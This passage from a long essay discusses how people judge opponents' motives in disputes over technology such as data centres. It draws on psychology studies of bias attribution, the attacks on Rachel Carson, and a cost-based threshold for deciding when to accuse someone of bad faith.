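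By these standards, Kehoe's critics could fairly have raised his industry funding, because he was asking the public to trust his judgement about how much lead was harmless. But his funding did not rebut his data from Mexican villagers. Doing that required finding out that the villagers used lead-glazed pottery, which exposed them to lead.

### A consultant's fee against a missing control group

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested whether people give a charge of bias the right weight, first with 439 American students and then with 199 adults from across the country. Each person read a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence attacking the research or the scientist. For the foot powder, the attack might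 be that the study had no control group, or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years.

People then rated their attitude to the truth of the claim on a six-point scale. The table shows the average change compared with people who read only the claim. Negative numbers mean less support.

| Extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
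| The scientist faked data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant. A conflict of interest did about as much damage as fraud or a serious flaw in the study. The attacks on the scientist's competence had no clear effect.

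It was reasonable for the participants to discount the scientist's claim somewhat because of the consulting fee. They knew nothing about the chemical and couldn't inspect the study, so they had only the scientist's word. But they don't seem to have distinguished between a reason to suspect the evidence and a reason to discard it. Company money makes favourable results more common, while a study with no control group can't show that the powder prevented anything, and faked data show nothing. It is also odd to worry about the fee and ignore a reputation for sloppiness, since careless work produces false results too.

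Barnes and colleagues think it unlikely that people failed to understand the criticisms of the method, because each one included an explicit statement that something was wrong with the study. Still, the claims were obscure and each attack was only a sentence long, so people who know a subject well might respond differently. In an earlier study by Wolters and colleagues, people rated the quality of a researcher's methods as far more important to credibility than the source of funding. People may believe that methods matter most and still react just as strongly when someone mentions money.

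Campaigners can allege bias with little effort. Finding a real flaw in a study can take weeks, while finding out that a researcher received a consultancy fee may take an afternoon and persuade as many people.

### The accuser's motives

Either side can accuse the other of a conflict of interest. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites claim that conflicts of interest are widespread in medicine. Defenders of vaccines point to the money Andrew Wakefield received from lawyers.

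An accuser usually has a motive too. If the data centre company's spokesman says that Martin is biased, he would probably say so whether or not it was true, so his accusation is little evidence of bias (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Lewis saw that people rarely apply the charge to themselves. The comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quote him as saying that Bulverism tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons".

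Applying the discount to only one speaker can decide what a listener concludes from the same two statements. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the wells will fall, then hears Martin say that they will and the engineer say that they are safe. If she discounts both as interested speakers, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.8, and she ends at about 23 percent. If she discounts only the engineer and treats Martin as a careful witness like Iris, with a ratio of 4, she ends at about 45 percent. If she discounts only Martin and gives the engineer's reassurance a ratio of 1/4, she ends at about 9 percent.

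A listener can apply the same rule to both sides and still discount one speaker more than another. Someone who would lose a career by giving the wrong answer has a stronger motive than someone who would lose a pleasant view, and a speaker who hides a payment deserves less trust than one who declares it. The listener should be able to explain why she treats the speakers differently, and should apply the same reasoning when it hurts the side she favours.

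The rule also applies to the listener. Carter and McKenna's last case is Diane, who grew up in a family like Tim's but accepts climate science because she finds the evidence good. Then she learns from reading about motivated reasoning that people are poor judges of why they believe things, and she can't rule out that she is like Tim. Carter and McKenna suggest that on some theories of knowledge this doubt alone could leave Diane without justification for her belief, though she has done nothing wrong.

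That seems too strong, because the same doubt would apply to nearly everyone who reads the research, whatever they believe. The philosopher Katia Vavova proposes a more moderate rule, that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Learning that bias is common gives Diane a small reason, and she can look for a better one. She could take a study whose conclusion she dislikes, check it no harder than she checked the ones she accepted, and see whether her estimate changes.

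## Why people misjudge opponents' motives, and what it costs

Few people check themselves for bias, because they can't feel it, but they easily find it in people who disagree with them. Psychologists have measured this difference for decades, mostly in arguments about politics. It helps explain why people who disagree about a technology so quickly accuse each other of lying.

### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

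Naive realism is the assumption that one sees the world as it is. In 1996, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described its consequences. People who make this assumption expect other sensible people with the same facts to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they first suppose that he hasn't heard the facts, so they tell him. If he still disagrees, they decide that he is irrational or biased. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross thought this was why people put too much hope in dialogue, since each side expects the other to come round once it has listened.

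Opponents also tend to think they are further apart than they are. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, compared how the two sides of the abortion debate saw the issue with how each assumed the other saw it. The two sides did differ in many ways, but people usually overestimated the differences.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people see less bias in themselves than in others. They described eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, to 24 Stanford students. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own tendency to show these biases at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might really be less biased than most people, so the researchers asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their own classmates. These students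 still rated themselves as less biased, averaging 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the typical classmate, even though a class as a whole can't be less biased than itself.

The students didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take. People notice these faults in themselves, such as when they put off an essay, but they don't notice themselves liking a study because of its conclusion.

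Telling people about a bias does little to help them see it in themselves. In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this. Only 24 percent of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too favorable, and 13 percent said their ratings had been too modest.

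The last experiment paired people who were subject to the same bias. Twenty pairs of strangers took a bogus test of "social intelligence", and the researchers randomly gave one person in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought better of the test than the low scorer did. People in those pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test more than their own score had influenced theirs (4.30 versus 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7).

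Nearly all of that difference came from the high scorers, who rated the influence at 5.00 for their partners and 3.67 for themselves. Low scorers gave 3.60 and 3.40. The low scorers' complaints looked more biased than the high scorers' praise, although random scores had produced both. The low scorers' verdicts were also more extreme, which partly excuses the high scorers. Thirty people is a small sample, but it would be worth knowing whether the same thing happens when a technology makes some people richer and others poorer. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has an obvious motive to criticise it. Its satisfied customers have an equally good motive to defend it, but fewer people mention theirs.

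Naive realism leads Martin to look for a source of bias in the company's engineer, and he soon settles on the engineer's salary. He sees only a sincere worry about water when he examines his own motives.

### Selfishness and hatred

People often attribute their opponents' views to selfishness. *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (Reeder, Pryor and colleagues, 2005) reports four studies, most of them about the Iraq war. Opponents of the war attributed more selfish motives to the decision to fight it than supporters did. When participants rated ordinary citizens, most of whom had nothing to gain from the war either way, each side saw principle in those who agreed with it and suspected the others of self-interest. Reeder told a reporter, in remarks reprinted in *None Evil or All Evil?*, that people struggle to believe that anyone who disagrees with them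 reached that view honestly.

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans how much a party engaged in political conflict out of love for its own side and how much out of hatred for the other. Each person rated either their own party or the opposing one. Representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians answered similar questions about support for violence on both sides of their conflict. The ratings in the table are best compared within a row.

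| Who is judging whom | Love of their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Americans on their own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans on the opposing party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis on Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis on Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians on Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians on Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

In the studies by Waytz and colleagues, every group thought that its own side was moved more by love than by hatred and that its opponents were moved more by hatred, though the Palestinians saw little difference between the two in their own case. These descriptions can't all be right, but the studies don't show who is wrong, because a group may judge itself too kindly as well as judge its opponents too harshly. By "bias", Waytz and colleagues mean only a tendency to answer in a certain way.

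In one study, researchers offered some of 331 Americans money for judging the other party's motives accurately. People without the offer rated hatred at 5.27 and love at 3.89 as motives of the other party. Those with the offer rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70. They may have known better all along, or the offer may have made them suspect that the obvious answer was wrong. Either way, when people first express a low opinion of their opponents, it isn't always what they would say after more thought.

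### More stupid than evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants judged both sides on six descriptions of poor thinking, such as "illogical", and six of bad character, such as "willing to harm others".

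In four studies, people on both sides rated their political opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, contrary to Charles Krauthammer's claim that liberals think conservatives are evil. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the first study rated opponents 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality. The second study, conducted in North Carolina three weeks after a vote on six state constitutional amendments, asked why so many people on each side had voted as they did. The ratings there were 4.18 and 3.19. They were 4.35 and 3.98 in a representative national sample, and 4.87 and 4.18 in the last study. People in the last study also overestimated how much the two parties despised each other.

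The result depends partly on how researchers ask the question. When the Pew Research Center asked people to compare the other party with the average American, 55 percent of Republicans called Democrats more immoral and 36 percent called them more unintelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47 and 38 percent. In Hartman and colleagues' first two studies, people also rated their own side as a little more unintelligent than immoral, which suggests that the insults about thinking were milder than the ones about morality.

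Two of those insults, "can't be reasoned with" and "don't appreciate facts", also come close to a common meaning of bad faith. Calling Martin stupid is kinder than calling him a liar, but it can have the same effect, because a neighbour who thinks he can't be reasoned with won't try.

### How many opponents approve of murder?

People can hold a mild opinion of their opponents on average and still believe alarming things about a minority of them. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024), Puryear, Kubin and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans about acts that nearly everyone condemns, including embezzlement, homicide and watching child pornography. In a sample of about 700 people chosen to resemble the country in age, sex and ethnicity, the average guess was that 23 percent of the other party found such acts acceptable. Republicans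 guessed that 15 percent of Democrats accept child pornography.

The true figures were far lower, but people overestimated their own party too, at 13 percent. Most people are bad at guessing small percentages, so the gap of about ten points between their guesses for the other party and for their own is a better measure of partisan suspicion. Offering half the sample 50 cents for an accurate guess did not significantly change the answers. Waytz and colleagues' offer of money had reversed their result, so it remains unclear how easily payment leads people to judge their opponents more fairly.

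The researchers also searched 5.9 million posts from 2013 to 2021 by about 5,800 politically committed Twitter users. The number of posts that used words such as "pedophile" or "sociopath" about political targets rose from a few dozen in 2013 to more than 500 a year from 2016. These are a small share of all the posts, and some may have referred to real crimes, but anyone who reads a lot of political argument online will have seen many of them.

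### How far this carries over to technology

Most of these figures describe how Democrats and Republicans see each other, and they may not apply to people who argue about data centres. The parties are old rivals, and many Americans see their party as part of who they are. The sides in a technology dispute are looser and often cut across the parties. For example, majorities of both parties oppose local data centres, and party barely predicts people's views on GM food. Martin and the engineer may vote the same way, and neither is likely to think the other approves of embezzlement.

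People have a more basic habit of suspecting bad motives, even well outside politics. Pronin's pairs were strangers who disagreed about a test. In *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) gave short stories about characters with several motives to 323 people in one experiment and 967 in another. In the first, readers expected the characters to act on their worst motive, and to behave worse than the readers themselves would have liked to. If a councillor votes for the data centre both because it will bring jobs and because her cousin owns the land, most people will probably assume she did it for her cousin.

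Suspicion also grows when people feel watched or threatened. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, a study of distrust in organisations, describes how people under scrutiny overestimate how much of other people's behaviour is aimed at them, and come to suspect their intentions. Kevin O'Leary would fit this pattern, as he received a wave of hostile comments about his data centre and decided that China was behind it. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Americans who felt more threatened judged the other party's motives more harshly. People who think a technology threatens their children or their livelihood may well judge its makers' motives more harshly too.

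Reeder and colleagues found the effect on other issues, including abortion and gay marriage, but mainly among people highly involved in those issues. In a technology dispute, the highly involved people would be the campaigners and the company's staff, who also make most of the public accusations. A resident who is mildly against the data centre may think no worse of the people who want it.

Technology disputes also differ from most political ones because real money is often at stake. Someone who says that a chemical company defends its product because it sells the product is usually right. He is more likely to be wrong if he then concludes that the company's scientists don't believe what they say. Wind farm developers could be wrong about the motive itself, because many of the objectors they called NIMBYs didn't have the selfish motive the word implies.

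### How suspicion confirms itself

Misjudging an opponent's motives can make a dispute more hostile. In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that the more people disagreed with someone, the more biased they thought that person was, and that this perception helped to explain why they chose aggressive ways of dealing with the disagreement. Because this finding was only a correlation, they also ran experiments in which they prompted some participants to see an adversary as biased. These participants responded with more hostility. Other people then judged those who behaved aggressively to be biased themselves and less deserving of cooperation.

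Each side's misjudgment reinforces the other's, even if neither intends it. Suppose the engineer decides that Martin is too biased to listen and stops answering his questions, leaving the company's lawyer to reply. Martin takes the lawyer's involvement as a sign that the company is hiding something and files a formal complaint, which confirms the engineer's opinion of him. If the company then offers a cooling system that uses no groundwater, Martin may think less of the idea because the company proposed it. Ross called this reactive devaluation and considered it the most stubborn obstacle that naive realism creates.

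Surveys show a similar but weak link outside the laboratory. Waytz and colleagues surveyed 498 Israelis and found that those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred than to love were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Some respondents may have already decided not to negotiate and then formed their view of Palestinian motives to justify that decision.

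Someone who accuses an opponent of bad faith can also end up dismissing all evidence against the charge. Suppose that after a reporter exposes Cole, someone says the landowner is paying Martin too. Martin denies it, and his accuser replies that a paid man would deny it. Martin shows his bank statements, and the accuser says the money must have come in cash.

The accuser is right that a denial proves little. If 98 percent of paid speakers and all unpaid ones would deny it, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, and should lower his suspicion by a hair. His mistake is to let it raise his suspicion. Before Martin has answered, the probability that he is paid must be an average of what it will be after each possible answer:

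P(paid) = P(paid | denies) × P(denies) + P(paid | admits) × P(admits)

The starting probability of guilt is an average of the probabilities after a denial and after an admission, so if a denial raises it, an admission must lower it. Anyone who becomes surer of Martin's guilt when he denies it would therefore have to become less sure if he confessed, which is absurd.

The accuser could protect himself by saying beforehand what would clear Martin. The Ethics Centre's *We shouldn't assume bad intent from those we disagree with* includes a similar question among those it recommends asking yourself in an argument. An accuser who can't answer it also loses a way to find out he is wrong. As *Stupidity, Immorality, and Political Differences* points out, if I take disagreement as proof that someone is stupid or wicked, only people who already agree with me can correct me.

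### Rachel Carson

In 1962 the American biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage that DDT and other long-lasting pesticides were doing to wildlife. Velsicol, which made two of the pesticides, tried to stop its publication. The company's lawyer wrote to her publisher that August, suggesting that "sinister influences" wanted to cut the use of farm chemicals in the West so that its food supply would shrink to the level of the communist countries. Robert White-Stevens, a scientist at the chemical company American Cyanamid, called Carson a fanatical defender of a cult. Other critics called her hysterical or a communist.

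Accusations of a communist plot did not address Rachel Carson's evidence, such as the deaths of robins on a Michigan campus after workers sprayed its elms with DDT. In May 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her on the dangers of long-lasting pesticides and recommended phasing them out. The United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972. Her suggestion that pesticides were an important cause of human cancer had weaker support, and critics had legitimate grounds to dispute it.

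The attacks mostly failed. *Silent Spring* was a best-seller, and the dispute gave it more publicity. But Carson was already a famous author with a determined publisher, and a factory inspector or a farmer with the same evidence might not have withstood the same attacks. Carson was dying of breast cancer while she finished and defended the book, and she kept the illness from the public, partly because she expected the industry to use it to question her objectivity. When people treat every personal connection to a subject as proof of bias, honest speakers have a reason to hide theirs.

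### When a liar gets the benefit of the doubt

Trusting a deceiver does harm too. The tobacco companies promised in 1954 to help find out whether smoking caused cancer, and everyone who took them for honest partners in that inquiry helped them delay action. On a smaller scale, a councillor wastes three evenings going through the water survey with Cole.

In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) examine the best-known advice in favour of charity: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." They point out that a deceiver can exploit people who follow this advice by pretending to be ignorant, if they forgive ignorance but not malice. An executive who knew about a danger can say that he "just didn't know", which makes him look less competent but protects his reputation for honesty.

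### How sure to be before acting

Nobody can avoid both errors entirely, so the sensible course is to weigh their costs, as Ruth and the builder did over the permit. Let *p* be the probability that a speaker is deceiving people. Acting on the charge costs C1 if it is false, and ignoring it costs C2 if it is true. To keep things simple, suppose that the right decision costs nothing in either case. Then

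expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × C1

expected cost of not acting = *p* × C2

Acting is better when (1 − *p*) × C1 is less than *p* × C2. Adding *p* × C1 to both sides turns this into C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), so one should act only if

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

Suppose Ruth suspects that Martin, her neighbour for twenty years, doesn't believe what he says about the wells. If she accuses him and is wrong, she loses a friend. If she says nothing and he is lying, she wastes an evening reading his studies. Even if losing the friendship would be only nineteen times as bad as wasting the evening, she should be 95 percent sure he is lying before she accuses him.

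Suppose a pesticide regulator suspects that a company has left bad results out of its safety file. Ordering an independent test would cost $5 million in fees and delay if the company was honest. Letting a dangerous product through would do $95 million of harm. The regulator should order the test if it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the company left out bad results.

Publicly accusing the company of fraud is a separate decision, and it might do $60 million of damage if the company is honest. Waiting to make the accusation also costs less once the test has begun and the product is off the market, perhaps $15 million if the company is guilty and uses the time to destroy records.

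| Action | Cost if the charge is false (C1) | Cost of not acting if it is true (C2) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth accuses Martin | 19 evenings | 1 evening | 95 percent |
| The regulator orders a test | $5 million | $95 million | 5 percent |
| The regulator alleges fraud | $60 million | $15 million | 80 percent |

Someone who sees a 23 percent chance of deception should therefore order the test, but shouldn't allege fraud or end a friendship over it. People who argue about whether to "assume good faith" often have different actions in mind.

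A false accusation usually harms someone other than the accuser. For the owner of an anonymous social media account, C1 is close to zero, so by the owner's own reckoning almost any suspicion is worth posting. Defamation law makes the accuser bear some of the cost, as O'Leary found when the people he had named sued him. The threshold also doesn't help someone who misestimates *p*. A regulator who thinks the worst of an industry might estimate a 2 percent risk at 10 percent and order a test that wasn't worth the money.

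### Presumptions, arguments and disclosure

Presuming good faith amounts to starting with a low *p*. It suits friends and neighbours, whose thresholds are high, and it may prevent a spiral of suspicion. Ballantyne and Ditto cite studies by Steven Fein and James Hilton in which suspicion made people less inclined to take others at their word and less inclined to like them. Fein and Hilton suggested that suspicious people may also become cold and guarded, which could make the people they suspect behave oddly and so look more suspicious. But Ballantyne and Ditto know of no research on whether Hanlon's advice makes anyone's judgements more accurate. They also point out that anyone who follows it assumes the other person is the one who is wrong. A neighbour who decides that Martin is a fool rather than a liar is being a little kinder, but still hasn't considered that the wells might fall. Ballantyne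 and Ditto recommend questioning one's own competence before explaining anyone else's mistake.

People who answer only the argument don't need to estimate *p*, which is a good reason to follow Davis's advice and usually leave motives alone. The company could have shown that Carson was wrong about the robins, if she was, without knowing anything about her politics. This approach works less well against someone like Dana, who will have moved on to the cattle by the time anyone has answered her about the wells. It also doesn't help with claims that listeners have to take on trust.

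Those claims are the best argument for making people disclose their interests. Requiring every speaker to name anyone paying them would have exposed Cole, or forced him to lie about something much easier to check than his beliefs. The requirement wouldn't be an accusation against anyone, because it would apply to every speaker. The council would have learned nothing new about Martin or Helen, whose interests were already obvious.

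Listeners don't always know how to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose the incentive, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Their listeners discounted the advice, but not enough, and ended up worse off than listeners who hadn't been told about the incentive.

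Experts may make no allowance at all for conflicts of interest. Leslie John and three colleagues reported in 2019 that telling randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal about authors' conflicts made no difference to how the reviewers rated the papers. By contrast, members of the public in Barnes and colleagues' experiment treated a consultant's fee as about as damaging as fraud. Disclosure would probably work better if it came with the data, so that people could check the claim instead of guessing how much to discount it.

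### Correcting the misperception

Puryear and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether telling people the facts about their political opponents would correct an unfairly low opinion of them. Participants learned about one person with opposing politics, and some also read that this person thought murder, embezzlement and other obvious wrongs were immoral. In an earlier survey, 80 percent of people had predicted that such information would change nothing.

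| Participants | What the researchers measured | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | How far the opponent seemed to lack human qualities such as reason and self-restraint | 3.83 | 3.06 |
| 174 | People who asked for a different teammate | 25.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| 810 | People who asked for a different teammate | 16.7 percent | 9.8 percent |
| 326 | Estimated share of the other party that approves of such wrongs | 15.4 percent | 8.5 percent |

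In another of the experiments, with 600 people, learning that an opponent enjoyed the same hobbies also helped, but less. Hearing that one opponent condemned all six wrongs could improve people's opinion of the whole party (last row of the table), but hearing that the opponent condemned only one did not change their estimate. The effect on behaviour was weaker in the one test that went beyond the individual opponent. Among the 202 people, 57 percent of those who got the information signed up to hear from an organisation that brings the parties together, compared with 45 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

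The experiments measured these effects within minutes, and Puryear and colleagues warn that other researchers have seen similar corrections wear off. Some corrections last longer, though. In 2021, Joseph Mernyk and three colleagues told Americans how few people in the other party supported political violence. This made the participants less supportive of violence themselves, and some of the effect remained about a month later. Researchers can't yet assure a town council that a correction made three months before a vote will still work when the vote is held.

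A correction of this kind also makes people less hostile without giving them evidence about whether their opponent is honest. Cole would condemn murder and embezzlement as readily as Iris would, so learning that he condemns them barely changes the probability that he is lying about the wells. In a technology dispute, a more relevant correction would address the accusation itself. Someone who believes that most opponents of data centres are paid could look at the polls, which show far more opponents than anyone could hire. But a correction has to be true of the people it describes. Telling the council that everyone who spoke that evening was sincere would have been accurate about Martin, Helen and Iris, but not about Cole and Dana.
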